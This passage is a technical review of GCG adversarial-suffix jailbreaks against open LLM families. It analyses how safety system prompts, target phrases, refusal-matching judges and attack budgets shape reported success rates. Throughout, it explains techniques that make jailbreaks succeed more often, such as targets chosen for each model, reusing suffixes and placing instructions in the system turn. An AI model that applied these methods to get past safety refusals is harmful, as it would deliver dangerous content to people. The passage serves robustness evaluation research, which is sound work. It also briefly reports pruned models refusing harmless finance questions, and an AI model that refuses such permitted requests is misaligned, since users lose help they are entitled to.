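On Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tested a universal GCG suffix optimized on 25 HEx-PHI requests. On requests not used in the search, pruning lowered the average harmfulness score from 0.281 to 0.002. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both willingness and useful detail, so 0.281 doesn't mean the attack succeeded on 28% of requests. It is unclear from the description whether the researchers ran a new search on the pruned model. If they reused the old suffix, a new one might have worked better.

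Pruning made the models generally more cautious, and they refused some harmless requests, such as questions about personal finance. But extra refusals don't explain the whole effect, because when the researchers also disabled refusal, the pruned models often answered harmful requests with incoherent text. The pruned models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the risks, and fine-tuning on harmful examples restored much of the lost ability, so the underlying knowledge remained.

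These results suggest that safety training can change more than the opening of a response. In Llama-3.1 and Qwen2.5, the researchers could remove much more of the harmful behaviour for a given loss of general ability than they could in the corresponding base models. In Mistral 7B Instruct, which had no specific safety training, they found no such separation between harmful behaviour and general ability once they had disabled refusal. In OLMo 3, which has published checkpoints from each stage of training, they found that a separation beyond refusal itself appeared only with direct preference optimization.

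Preference optimization thus seems to reorganize how a model produces harmful answers, and also teaches it to refuse. Mistral lacks this reorganization, but that probably isn't why the safety-trained models are better protected from GCG. An ordinary Llama-3.1 model still has the weights that support harmful answers, and a suffix that gets past the refusal can still use them.

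## Default system prompts

Llama-2-chat's resistance depends partly on its default system prompt. After Arditi and colleagues deleted the model's refusal direction, it still complied with few harmful requests when that prompt was present, but it complied with many more without it. The prompt tells the model to avoid harmful content, and Vicuna's default does not. If researchers test each model with its own default, part of the gap between families may come from the prompts rather than the weights.

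### What the prompts contain

Llama-2-chat's original six-sentence default prompt tells the model to answer "as helpfully as possible, while being safe" and rules out harmful, unethical, racist, sexist, toxic, dangerous or illegal content. It also tells the model to give unbiased and positive answers, explain when a question makes no sense, and avoid giving false information. Meta later dropped this text as the default.

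*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) lists the system prompts used in its attacks on several model families.

| Model | System prompt used | Mentions safety or harm |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | Meta's six-sentence safety prompt | Yes |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | The same text as for Llama-2-chat | Yes |
| Mistral 7B | Four sentences asking for care, respect and truth, and for no harmful, unethical, prejudiced or negative content | Yes |
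| Vicuna | Two sentences describing a chat with a helpful, detailed and polite assistant | No |
| R2D2 | Almost the same text as for Vicuna | No |
| Gemma 7B | None | – |

Mistral models do not use a system prompt, so Andriushchenko and colleagues placed the safety text at the start of the user's message. Mistral 7B Instruct gets no safety instruction unless the person running it adds one. Gemma 7B has no standard system prompt, so the researchers used none.

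The default system prompt may also depend on which version of the software builds the full prompt. Researchers who report using the default have not fully described their setup unless they also include the system prompt's text.

### How a safety prompt affects the search

The target loss depends on both the system prompt and the suffix, but GCG can change only the suffix. A safety prompt should make an affirmative opening less likely, so the search starts from a higher loss. If the prompt cuts the probability of the first target token from 1% to 0.01%, for example, the starting loss rises by about 4.6.

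A higher starting loss does not mean that the attack will fail. In HarmBench, the model always produces its most probable next token, so the attack gets past the opening if complying becomes more likely than refusing. The log odds measure this:

m = log [p(comply) / p(refuse)]

The model starts to comply when m is above zero.

Suppose m is −6 for a carefully trained model and −2 for a weakly trained one. If the best suffix GCG finds raises m by 7, the models end at 1 and 5, and the attack works on both. If a safety prompt lowers m by 3 on each model, the same suffix leaves the first at −2, where it refuses, and the second at 2, where it still complies. A safety prompt could therefore account for much of Llama-2-chat's measured resistance and yet do little for Vicuna.

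Real effects are unlikely to add up this neatly, because GCG usually runs with the system prompt in place and can search for a suffix that works against that particular text. The attention results from Ben-Tov and colleagues suggest one way this might happen. A suffix that captures more attention leaves less for everything else, presumably including any safety instructions.

Researchers who optimize a suffix without the safety prompt and then add the prompt are testing only whether that suffix still works. To learn whether the prompt makes the model harder to attack, they have to run a new search with the prompt in place. The first test will probably make the prompt look more protective than it is.

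In the original GCG paper's test on harmful strings, the suffix made up the whole user message, so GCG could edit all of the input except the template and any system prompt. Zou and colleagues report a final loss of 0.3 on Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 0.1 on Vicuna. The fixed text in the Llama-2 template, whatever it was, did not keep the loss high. The remaining difference could come from either the fixed text or the weights.

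### The same model with and without its prompt

The clearest measurement of a default system prompt's effect comes from models that Arditi and colleagues edited to remove the refusal direction, not from GCG attacks. The default prompt lowered the edited Llama-2-7B-chat's compliance by 57 percentage points but hardly changed the edited Qwen 7B's.

The result shows that Llama-2-chat can follow written safety instructions even when its usual refusal mechanism no longer works. Successful GCG suffixes also suppress the refusal direction, but if that were all they did, the safety prompt might still stop many attacks on Llama-2-chat.

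Arditi and colleagues used 159 of HarmBench's standard requests. Mazeika and colleagues report GCG results separately for a test split that appears to contain the same 159, so the two papers' results can be roughly compared. On that split, GCG succeeded 79.2% of the time against Qwen 7B Chat and 32.1% against Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Model | Refusal direction removed, default prompt (%) | Refusal direction removed, no system prompt (%) | GCG in HarmBench (%) |
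|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 79.2 | 74.8 | 79.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 22.6 | 79.9 | 32.1 |

For Qwen, GCG worked about as well as removing the refusal direction. For Llama-2-chat, GCG's success rate is much closer to the rate for the model with that direction removed when the safety prompt is used than when it isn't. We would expect this if HarmBench ran Llama-2-chat with the safety prompt and GCG mainly suppressed refusal. But GCG may have failed to suppress refusal in many of its attacks on Llama-2-chat, in which case we can't infer from these rates whether HarmBench used the prompt. Running GCG on Llama-2-chat with and without the prompt would distinguish between these explanations.

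### Which prompt each study used for Llama-2-chat

The two main sources of GCG results don't make clear which system prompt was used. Zou and colleagues describe their setup as the "default conversation template without any modifications" but do not give the text in describing the experiment. Elsewhere they illustrate the attack with a system prompt that asks for helpful and not harmful responses, but that example shows which part of the input the user controls and is not evidence of what Llama-2-chat received.

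HarmBench's description of its Llama 2 models covers their sizes and safety training but does not mention a system prompt. Mazeika and colleagues do class system prompts, along with safety training, as a model-level defence, and list them among the factors that may affect robustness. However, their results contain only one entry for each combination of model and attack, so the comparison does not allow the thorough examination of system prompts that they suggest its size makes possible.

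Qi and colleagues state that they kept Llama 2's official system prompt in their GCG tests. Their best universal suffixes still often succeeded against Llama-2-7B-chat.

This makes it hard to blame the prompt for the wide range of universal-suffix results, from 20.0% in HarmBench to 84% in the original paper. With one prompt, Qi and colleagues obtained rates that differed by 29 points between two sets of requests. Repeated searches by Meade and colleagues showed that luck also matters a great deal for universal suffixes. The prompt may have contributed, but differences in requests and luck could produce most of the range.

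For individual suffixes, the system prompt is a more plausible cause of the difference between HarmBench's 34.5% and the original paper's 56%. Andriushchenko and colleagues also quote a rate of 54% from an earlier study that used the same 50 AdvBench requests as theirs, but they do not say which system prompt that study used. Luck should affect these figures less, because each averages over many separate searches. A safety prompt in one study but not another could explain some or all of the difference of about 20 points, but so could differences in requests, judges and search effort.

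The system prompt is unlikely to be the main reason for the 4.2% success rate that Wan and colleagues measured on Llama-2-7B-chat. Qi and colleagues got far higher rates with the official prompt in place, even though each of their suffixes had to work on many requests.

### Safety prompts on other models

If Llama-2's prompt were enough to produce Llama-2-chat's resistance, other models should become resistant when they receive it. The results are mixed.

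GCG overcame DistilLlama2-7B within a few steps, even though Meade and colleagues had trained this copy of Llama-2-chat with Llama 2's system prompt. A model can therefore learn to refuse when the safety prompt is present and still be easy to attack.

OpenChat 3.5, by contrast, complied with far fewer direct requests when Meade and colleagues gave it Llama 2's safety prompt than it did in HarmBench. The prompt may therefore make a model with little safety training refuse direct requests. It is unknown whether the prompt also protects against suffixes optimized on OpenChat itself, because the suffixes that failed on it were optimized on other models.

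Andriushchenko and colleagues tested several models with safety prompts, but used a different attack. They placed each request in a handwritten template that tells the model to comply, then used random search, which makes random changes to a suffix and keeps those that make the reply more likely to begin with "Sure". They ran the attack on 50 AdvBench requests and counted a response as a success only if GPT-4 gave it the highest possible score.

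Llama-2 and Llama-3 are the most useful models to compare because both had the same system prompt. With the template alone, the attack succeeded on none of the requests to either model. After random search, it succeeded on 50% of requests to Llama-2-7B-chat and 100% of requests to Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Models with the same safety prompt can therefore differ greatly in their resistance to the same attack. This ranking may not hold for GCG, which uses gradients and a longer target phrase.

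The researchers removed even this difference by starting the search on harder requests from a suffix that had worked on an easier one, which raised the success rate on Llama-2-7B-chat to 100%. Their attack also succeeded on every request to Mistral 7B with its safety prompt in place. These results show that a safety prompt does not stop a well-adapted attack. They don't show how much the prompt slowed the attack, because the researchers did not report matching runs without it.

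None of this replaces a direct test with GCG. Zou and colleagues, Mazeika and colleagues and Meade and colleagues do not report giving Vicuna or Mistral the Llama-2 prompt and running the search again. Such a test would be simple with Vicuna v1.5 and Llama-2-chat, which share their pretrained weights. Let A(model, prompt) be the attack success rate after a new search with the given prompt. The gap between the two models with their own prompts is then

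A(Vicuna, short) − A(Llama-2, safety) = [A(Vicuna, short) − A(Llama-2, short)] + [A(Llama-2, short) − A(Llama-2, safety)]

The first bracket compares the two models under the same prompt, so it measures how much of the gap comes from the models themselves. The second measures the effect of the safety prompt on Llama-2-chat. Running Vicuna with the safety prompt would show whether the prompt protects both models equally. In the earlier invented example, the prompt does not protect them equally, because it blocks the attack only on the carefully trained model.

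### Resistance without a safety prompt

It is uncertain whether Llama-2-chat would still be harder to attack than Vicuna if neither had a system prompt. The DistilLlama2-7B results suggest that it would be, because they point to a difference in the weights that protects Llama-2-chat. Meta also used context distillation to train Llama-2-chat to answer as if a safety instruction were present, so some of the prompt's effect may already be in the weights. But the prompt's large effect on the edited Llama-2-chat shows that the written instruction adds something, at least once the refusal direction is removed. The gap with Vicuna would probably shrink without the prompt, but there is no good basis for estimating by how much.

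Gemma-7B is better evidence that a model can resist attacks without a safety prompt, because suffixes optimized on other models failed on it even with no system prompt. Andriushchenko and colleagues also tested it without a system prompt, and their handwritten template alone succeeded on 20% of requests. Adding random search raised this to 84%, and starting the search from a suffix that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. Gemma therefore has some resistance of its own, especially to transferred suffixes, but a direct search can overcome it.

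R2D2 is a stronger example. In the tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, its system prompt is a two-sentence description of a polite assistant that is nearly identical to Vicuna's and does not mention safety. If Mazeika and colleagues used the same prompt in HarmBench, then R2D2 resisted every individual GCG suffix on standard requests without safety instructions in its prompt. In any case, R2D2's training against GCG is a much more likely explanation for that result than its system prompt.

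The evidence is weaker for Llama-3. The 100% success rate for random search comes from a run that used Llama-2's safety prompt, so it does not show how the model behaves without one. The low GCG success rates in other studies are evidence of resistance without a safety prompt only if those studies left the prompt out.

### When the attacker controls the system prompt

A system prompt protects a model only while the attacker can't change it. Users of a chatbot on a company's website usually can't, but someone who has downloaded the weights can delete or replace the prompt.

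Results on Anthropic's Claude models, which are not open-weight, show that control of the system turn can greatly affect an attack's success rate. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested Claude with a suffix found on GPT-4 and their own handwritten instructions. With one attempt per request, moving part of the instructions from the user's message to the system turn raised the success rate from 2% to 90% on Claude 2.0 and from 4% to 68% on Claude 3 Haiku. The same change lowered the rate from 86% to 70% on Claude 3 Sonnet and left it at zero on Claude 2.1.

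A company that runs Llama-2-chat behind a fixed safety prompt should test it with that prompt, because its users will interact with the two together. To judge the risk of releasing the weights, researchers should also test the model without the prompt, since anyone who downloads the weights can remove it.

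## Refusal wording, target phrases and token vocabularies

GCG's target phrase can also make one model look more robust than another. The original setup uses a phrase beginning "Sure, here is" for every model, but chat models differ in how they usually begin a helpful answer. If a model rarely begins with "Sure", the search has to make that opening more likely as well as overcome the refusal.

### What a mismatched target adds to the loss

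The effect is easiest to see in the first token of the target phrase. Let c be the probability that the model complies in any form, and let s be the share of its compliant answers that begin with that token. If refusals never begin with it, the token's probability is c × s, and its part of the target loss is

−log(c × s) = −log c − log s

The term −log c comes from the model's tendency to refuse, and −log s comes from the mismatch. Suppose two models are equally likely to comply, but one begins half of its compliant answers with "Sure" and the other only 1%. The mismatch adds 0.7 to the first model's loss and 4.6 to the second's. The difference of 3.9 has nothing to do with safety, but it raises the second model's loss as much as being 50 times less likely to comply would.

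A harmful answer doesn't have to begin with the target phrase. In *PAL*, Sitawarin, Mu and colleagues (2024) adapted GCG to attack OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo without access to its weights. Only 6 of their 37 successful attacks on one version of the model produced the target phrase word for word. In other cases the model used a contraction, opened with a different friendly phrase or went straight into the content. Optimizing for the exact wording therefore wastes some of the search effort.

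### A space at the start of the reply

Llama-2-7B-chat almost always begins its reply with a space token. The standard GCG target starts directly with "Sure", and Sitawarin and colleagues found it much harder to make the model skip the space than to let it produce one first. Their improved attack, GCG++, can add the space to the target. It also fixes some inefficiencies in the original code, such as testing the same suffix twice, and can replace the target loss with a margin loss. The margin loss falls to zero once each target token is more likely than every alternative, so raising the tokens' probabilities further doesn't reduce the loss.

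After 500 steps, GCG++ succeeded on 80% of 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with 56% for standard GCG. In one passage the paper attributes this whole increase to the space, but its detailed results show a smaller effect. Adding only the space to standard GCG raised success to 62% after 500 steps and 76% after 1,000, while standard GCG stayed at 56%. With the code fixes but not the space, success was 78%.

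The table gives success rates after 500 steps. A success here means the model produced the target phrase word for word, whether or not a harmful answer followed.

| Attack | Loss | Space in target | Llama-2-7B-chat (%) | Vicuna-7B (%) | OpenChat 3.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GCG | Standard | No | 56 | 86 | 70 |
| GCG++ | Standard | No | 78 | 90 | 76 |
| GCG++ | Standard | Yes | 80 | 22 | 54 |
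| GCG++ | Margin | No | 64 | 96 | 80 |
| GCG++ | Margin | Yes | 80 | 84 | 36 |

The gap between Vicuna and Llama-2-chat is 30 points with standard GCG and 16 points with the version that works best on each model. About half of the original gap therefore came from the details of the attack, though these figures are rough, with only 50 requests per model.

Adding the space had the opposite effect on Vicuna. With the standard loss, it cut success from 90% to 22%, so using the space on both models would have reversed their ranking and made Vicuna look far more robust than Llama-2-chat. Vicuna may still have complied in many of the failed cases, because the test required an exact match.

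Sitawarin and colleagues suggest that Llama-2-chat's tendency comes from the way its training text was formatted. Fine-tuning is the more likely source, since Vicuna v1.5 has the same pretraining and the same tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. This comparison assumes they attacked version 1.5, which they used elsewhere in the paper.

The GCG++ experiments also used Llama-2-chat with its six-sentence safety prompt, which the paper prints in full. GCG++ reached an 80% success rate despite the prompt. Standard GCG reached 56%, the same figure as in the original GCG paper. The original experiment could therefore have included the safety prompt too, although the two studies defined success differently.

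### Targets chosen for each model

Llama-3 usually begins a helpful answer with "Here", not "Sure". *AdvPrefix* changed only the opening of the target and reran GCG on Llama-3. The search reached lower losses and succeeded more often.

They then automated the choice of target phrase. For each attacked model and request, they collected possible response openings from models whose refusal training had been undone. They favoured openings to which the attacked model already assigned a fairly high probability and which it tended to continue with a full harmful answer.

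The table compares these targets with the standard one, using 20-token suffixes, 50 AdvBench requests and the average of four runs. The strict judge counted a response as incomplete if, for example, the model repeated the target phrase and stopped, and as unfaithful if the answer was off-topic, vague or unrealistic.

| Model | Target | Success (%) | Direct refusal (%) | Incomplete (%) | Unfaithful (%) |
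|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Standard | 13.0 | 72.3 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Chosen for the model | 24.0 | 70.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 12.8 | 45.6 | 22.1 | 19.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | Chosen for the model | 54.6 | 23.7 | 4.1 | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 16.8 | 48.3 | 16.8 | 18.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chosen for the model | 45.0 | 18.0 | 4.0 | 33.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Standard | 11.2 | 4.0 | 17.0 | 67.8 |
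| Gemma-2-9B | Chosen for the model | 42.0 | 17.0 | 6.0 | 35.0 |

Llama-2-chat, Llama-3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2 look about equally robust when attacked with the standard target. With targets chosen for each model, the attack succeeds about twice as often on the three newer models as on Llama-2-chat. Much of the newer models' apparent robustness therefore came from a poorly suited target.

Better wording reduced Llama-2-chat's direct refusals only from 72.3% to 70.0%, while it cut Llama-3's by about half. This suggests that the refusal itself is the main obstacle with Llama-2-chat.

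The researchers used the same judge to choose the targets and to score the results, which could favour the chosen targets, but they report similar relative gains with three other judges. They did not test Vicuna or Mistral, so the experiment doesn't show how much the gap with those models would shrink. The paper's headline result, an increase from 14% to 80% on Llama-3, comes from optimizing the whole prompt, so it is not comparable with results from optimizing only a suffix.

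In *Augmented Adversarial Trigger Learning*, Wang and Qi (2025) report that standard GCG succeeded on 99.1% of AdvBench requests to Vicuna, 97% to Mistral and 66% to Llama-2-chat. They then used a different target, put more weight on the target tokens to which the model assigned the lowest probability, and discouraged typical refusals. With these changes, the success rate was at least 99% on all three models.

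The gap in success rates disappeared, but Llama-2-chat was still harder to attack than Vicuna. The improved search needed an average of 41 steps on Llama-2-chat and 4 on Vicuna. The researchers changed several parts of the objective together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the target phrase.

When Wang and Qi gave Mistral the Llama-2-chat system prompt and ran standard GCG, the attack's success rate fell from 97% to 87.1%, and the search took about twice as many steps. The prompt made Mistral somewhat harder to attack, but Mistral was still far less resistant than Llama-2-chat.

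### Loosening the target

Another option is to require less of the target phrase. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding not Forcing*, argue that the standard target restricts the search unnecessarily by requiring a particular opening that the model might not choose and by penalizing small differences in wording or layout near the end of the phrase.

Models format their answers differently. When asked for numbered steps, Llama-3 and Gemma put the step headings in bold after a blank line, while Llama-2-chat used plain text after a single line break. A target written in one layout has a higher loss on a model that usually uses the other, even if both models give the same harmful answer.

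Yang and colleagues measured this effect on Llama-3. After a successful attack, the model complied in words other than the standard target that GCG optimizes for, and the loss on that target stayed well above the range of 0.04 to 0.24 that they found for the model's own answers to harmless requests.

The two main changes to the attack were to write the desired opening into the prompt, to tell the model how to begin, and to calculate the loss only on the first few tokens of that opening. The optimized string also came before the request instead of after it. Each string had to work on many requests, so the results are most comparable to those for universal suffixes.

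On 200 standard HarmBench requests, the new method raised average success over three runs from 31.5% to 85.2% on Llama-3-8B and from 50.8% to 77.8% on Llama-2-7B-chat. The baseline already used a suitable opening for each model, such as "Here is" for Llama-3, so the improvement came from more than replacing "Sure". The baseline's results also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 28 points on Llama-3, while the new method's was below 2 points on both models.

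Shortening the scored part of the target, with no other change, lowered success below the baseline, to 25.8% on Llama-3 and 20.7% on Llama-2-chat. Writing the opening into the prompt, with no other change, gave 51.0% on Llama-3 and 81.7% on Llama-2-chat. Most of the benefit therefore came from telling the model which opening to use, which changes the attacker's prompt as well as the target.

The improved attack also widened some differences between families. Suffixes optimized on Llama-3 worked on 88.2% of requests to Vicuna, up from 17.8% for the baseline, but on only 21.0% of requests to Llama-2-chat and 10.7% to Gemma-7B. A rigid target can't be the only reason that suffixes fail on Llama-2-chat and Gemma, because the same suffixes worked on most requests to Vicuna.

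### A compliant opening without a harmful answer

A target can also fail in the opposite way, when the search finds a suffix that produces the right kind of opening but no harmful answer. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, for example, a universal suffix drew off-topic answers from two Qwen2.5 models. On a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1, the 14-billion-parameter model averaged 0.049 and the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 0.026, even though these were the same 25 requests used to optimize the suffix. The same method scored 0.286 on Llama-3.1-8B.

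A judge that counts every non-refusal as a success would rank these Qwen models as highly vulnerable, while the harmfulness scores make them look almost immune. Neither conclusion is safe, because the suffix stopped the models from refusing but also made their answers stray from the request. A different target, or a suffix optimized for one request, might have kept the answers on topic. In the comparison by Eddoubi and colleagues, suffixes optimized for individual requests worked fairly often on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B.

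Llama-2-chat can fail in the same way. In one example from Sitawarin and colleagues, the model agreed to a request for malicious software, then explained the benefits of an ordinary programming tool named in the suffix. They report that off-topic answers often relate to words in the suffix, which is a risk when the search can use any token that lowers the loss.

On newer models, a better search for the standard target may not solve the problem. *AdvPrefix* tested this by prefilling the response with the standard target phrase, which has the same effect as reducing the target loss to zero. Direct refusals disappeared, but the success rate was not much higher than GCG's. The models still gave incomplete or unfaithful answers, and in one example, a model responded to a request about explosives with gardening advice.

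This explains Gemma-2's unusual results with the standard target. The model directly refused only 4.0% of requests, but the attack succeeded on 11.2% because most of the answers were unfaithful. The researchers suggest that developers may have trained newer models to recover after a standard affirmative opening. If so, the training did not carry over well to other openings, since success on Gemma-2 rose to 42.0% with targets chosen for the model.

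### Lists of refusal phrases

The wording of a refusal also affects how researchers score the attack. Phrase matching works well when a model always refuses in familiar words. Wang and Qi note that most refusals contain the word "I", even though their wording otherwise varies.

Phrase matching counts an attack as successful if the response contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. It can therefore count an unfamiliar refusal, a joke or an off-topic answer as a success. It can also count a harmful answer as a refusal if the model uses a listed phrase and then complies.

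The list Wan and colleagues tested has 37 entries. Some, such as "I apologize", are clear signs of refusal, but others, such as "never", "is not" and "I must", can easily appear in a harmful answer.

Llama-2-chat often adds warnings to its responses, which makes the second mistake more likely. Sitawarin and colleagues print five of its responses that they had judged harmful by hand, and at least two contain phrases on this list. In one, the model warned that the activity was illegal and then gave the instructions. Phrase matching would count these responses as refusals, making Llama-2-chat look more robust than it was.

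In the responses that Wan and colleagues labelled by hand, phrase matching missed 7 of the 48 successful attacks but wrongly counted 27 other responses as successes. Its total was therefore 68, about 40% more than the hand labels.

Refusal style can also mislead more sophisticated judges. *AdvPrefix* compared hand labels for 800 GCG responses with the verdicts of three existing automated judges. None of the judges mistook a direct refusal for a success, but they often accepted incomplete or unfaithful answers. On Gemma-2, the success rate was about 10% according to the hand labels and nearly 40% according to some of the automated judges.

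A judge that works well on Llama-2-chat can overestimate attack success on Gemma-2, because the two models fail to comply in different ways. To compare families fairly, researchers need a judge they have checked on responses from each one.

### Does a larger vocabulary hide the suffix?

Newer models often have larger token vocabularies, which give GCG more possible suffixes to search. Llama-2-chat has about 32,000 tokens, Llama-3 about 128,000 and Gemma about 256,000. For a 20-token suffix and a vocabulary of V tokens, there are about 20 × V ways to change one token. If the search tests 512 candidates per step, it covers this share of them:

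512 / (20 × V)

Each step explores 0.08% of the available space on Llama-2-chat, 0.02% on Llama-3 and 0.01% on Gemma, so the share on Gemma is an eighth of that on Llama-2-chat.

But the search doesn't need to test a large share of the changes. It needs to find one that helps. If G of the possible changes would lower the loss enough, and the search picks its candidates at random, the chance of finding at least one in a step is about

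1 − (1 − G / (20 × V))^512

If G is 1,000 for every model, the chance is about 55% for Llama-2-chat, 18% for Llama-3 and 10% for Gemma. If the number of useful changes instead grows in proportion to the vocabulary, the chance is about 55% for all three. A larger vocabulary makes a random search harder only if the extra tokens are less useful on average.

GCG also draws its candidates from the gradient shortlist, not from the whole vocabulary. With the default settings that Sitawarin and colleagues used, the shortlist has 256 tokens for each of the 20 positions, or 5,120 possible changes, so the 512 candidates are a tenth of the shortlist whatever the size of the vocabulary. A larger vocabulary could help the attacker by offering better tokens to shortlist if the gradient ranks tokens well, but it may fill the shortlist with more tokens that only appear useful if the ranking is poor.

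The gradient seems to help moderately. When Sitawarin and colleagues replaced the gradient shortlist in GCG++ with random candidates, success on Llama-2-7B-chat after 1,000 steps was 78%, compared with 94% for the full attack. The random search still beat standard GCG, which stayed at 56%, even though it tested well under 0.1% of the possible changes per step.

Andriushchenko and colleagues had more success with random search on Llama-3 than on Llama-2-chat, even though Llama-3's vocabulary is four times as large. Vocabulary size should matter most in an attack like this, which doesn't use gradients. In *AdvPrefix*, changing only the target raised success on Llama-3 from 12.8% to 54.6%, which also suggests that vocabulary isn't the main obstacle there.

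The search succeeds far more often on Vicuna than on Llama-2-chat. Vocabulary can't explain this gap, because the two models share a tokenizer and so the search has the same tokens available on both.

GCG searches over tokens, but a user sends text, and some token sequences change when the tokenizer converts them to text and back. GCG normally discards such candidates. Wan and colleagues turned this filter off for Llama-3, so some of their suffixes may have changed in the conversion and stopped working. That could have lowered the success rate they measured without making Llama-3 any safer.

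## Attack budgets

Researchers usually give GCG the same budget on every model, so the success rate depends partly on how quickly the search succeeds. GCG may find a working suffix within a few steps on an easy model, but may still be making progress on a harder one when the budget runs out.

To see how much the attack budget can matter, suppose each step has a fixed chance of finding a working suffix, 5% on one hypothetical model and 0.1% on another.

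| Steps allowed | Success on easier model (%) | Success on harder model (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 92 | 5 | 87 |
| 500 | 100 | 39 | 61 |
| 5,000 | 100 | 99 | 1 |

All three gaps are between the same two models. A researcher who stopped the attack after 50 steps would call the second model robust, while one who stopped after 5,000 would see almost no difference between the two.

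Search speed varies between models. GCG needed only a few steps to reach high gains on Vicuna-7B and on the models that Meade and colleagues had fine-tuned from the Llama 2 base model. Some of their searches had not converged after 24 hours, including some on models with preference optimization for safety, and they list this as a limitation. Wang and Qi's improved search needed about ten times as many steps on Llama-2-chat as on Vicuna.

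More steps do not always help, though. When Sitawarin and colleagues doubled the number of steps on Llama-2-7B-chat, standard GCG did no better, while the success rate of their improved version rose from 80% to 94%. A success rate that levels off can therefore mean that the search is stuck and that a better one would keep finding suffixes.

### Counting the original budget

Zou and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, or 256,000 evaluations for a single suffix. Each evaluation runs the model on the whole prompt and the target phrase. These evaluations use by far the most compute, since each step needs only one backward pass to compute the gradient.

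Counting arithmetic operations makes it easier to compare models of different sizes. *Claudini* (2026), a project in which AI agents designed new attack algorithms, uses an estimate taken from earlier work by Boreiko and colleagues:

operations per evaluation ≈ 2 × N × t

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding token embeddings, and t is the number of tokens in the input and output. A model with 7 billion such parameters and a 100-token sequence needs about 1.4 trillion operations per evaluation. The original budget is therefore roughly 3.6 × 10¹⁷ operations per suffix. A model ten times as large would need ten times as many operations for the same number of steps.

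Many papers instead state their limits as running time, which makes them harder to compare. In HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues report about 20 minutes per suffix on a 7-billion-parameter model. Meade and colleagues allowed up to 24 hours, but for universal suffixes optimized on 25 requests. That is up to about 58 minutes per request, roughly three times the HarmBench figure.

Attack time also depends on the hardware. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, needed 85 minutes per suffix for Llama-2-7B-chat on an older graphics card, using the original number of candidates. With a one-hour limit on the same hardware, GCG can run only about a ninth as many evaluations on a 70-billion-parameter model as on an 8-billion-parameter one, so the larger model may look more robust simply because GCG tested fewer suffixes.

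### What more candidates buy

Li and colleagues also ran GCG with far fewer candidates tested per step. They optimized a separate suffix for each of 100 AdvBench requests and used HarmBench's classifier to judge success. They then kept the smaller search but changed the gradient calculation to better predict the effect of swapping a token. The table gives the success rates, with the time per suffix in brackets.

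| Model | Original number of candidates | Fewer candidates | Fewer candidates, improved gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 44% (85 min) | 38% (3 min) | 68% (3 min) |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | 40% (170 min) | 33% (6 min) | 52% (6 min) |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 92% (85 min) | 74% (3 min) | 93% (3 min) |

With about 28 times as much computing time, the success rate rose by 18 points on Mistral but only 6 on Llama-2-7B-chat, widening the gap from 36 to 48 points. If the gap came mainly from a tight budget, the larger search should have narrowed it.

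The improved gradient helped Llama-2-7B-chat much more, adding 30 points in the same 3 minutes and reducing the gap to 25 points. Testing more candidates seems a poor use of extra computation on Llama-2-chat, at least when the gradient is a weak guide to which ones are worth testing. The experiment doesn't show what more steps or restarts would have achieved.

A limited attack budget can hide or exaggerate a difference between models. If the limit is so low that the search often fails even on an easy model, both models will have low success rates, which hides the difference. A moderate limit can exaggerate it, because attacks on the easy model reach their maximum success rate while attacks on the hard one do not. Only a curve of success rate against computation can show which case a single figure comes from.

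### Why the universal suffix did better on Llama-2-chat

The budget might also help explain the surprising result in the original paper, where a universal suffix succeeded on 84% of requests to Llama-2-7B-chat but individual suffixes succeeded on only 56%.

The universal search did more computation per suffix. It evaluated each candidate on every request added so far, up to 25, so it could require as many as 25 × 256,000 = 6.4 million evaluations. The actual total would have been lower because the search began with one request and added the others gradually. If it added them evenly over the 500 steps, it would have averaged 13 requests per step, for a total of about 3.3 million evaluations.

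The universal search used its extra evaluations to test each candidate against more requests, not to try more suffixes. Both versions ran for 500 steps with 512 candidates per step, so both considered at most 256,000 candidates and made at most 500 token changes. Testing against more requests should help the search find suffixes that work broadly, and it may also reduce the effect of misleading gradients from any one request.

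Zou and colleagues ran AutoPrompt with the same number of steps and candidates as GCG. On Llama-2-7B-chat, its individual suffixes succeeded more often than its universal one, as expected (45% versus 35%). The extra evaluations are therefore not enough by themselves to make universal suffixes more successful.

Adding requests gradually may matter more. Once GCG has a suffix that works on the first request, it uses that suffix as the starting point for the next, whereas each individual search starts from scratch. When Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked Llama-2-7B-chat with random search, reusing a suffix from an easier request doubled their success, and something similar could have helped the universal version of GCG. AutoPrompt's universal search added requests in the same way but did not benefit, perhaps because it rarely found a good suffix to reuse.

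Luck is probably also a large part of the explanation, since the 84% comes from a single suffix. Li and colleagues repeated the universal search ten times for each model, using the smaller number of candidates. They optimized each suffix on ten AdvBench requests and tested it on the remaining 510, then ran a separate test on HarmBench's standard requests.

| Model | Requests | Average of ten runs (%) | Worst run (%) | Best run (%) |
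|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | AdvBench | 26.7 | 0.4 | 55.8 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | AdvBench | 21.0 | 0.0 | 37.1 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | AdvBench | 56.5 | 34.5 | 92.2 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | HarmBench | 56.9 | 33.0 | 66.5 |
| Llama-2-13B-chat | HarmBench | 37.4 | 13.5 | 64.5 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | HarmBench | 75.0 | 37.5 | 90.5 |

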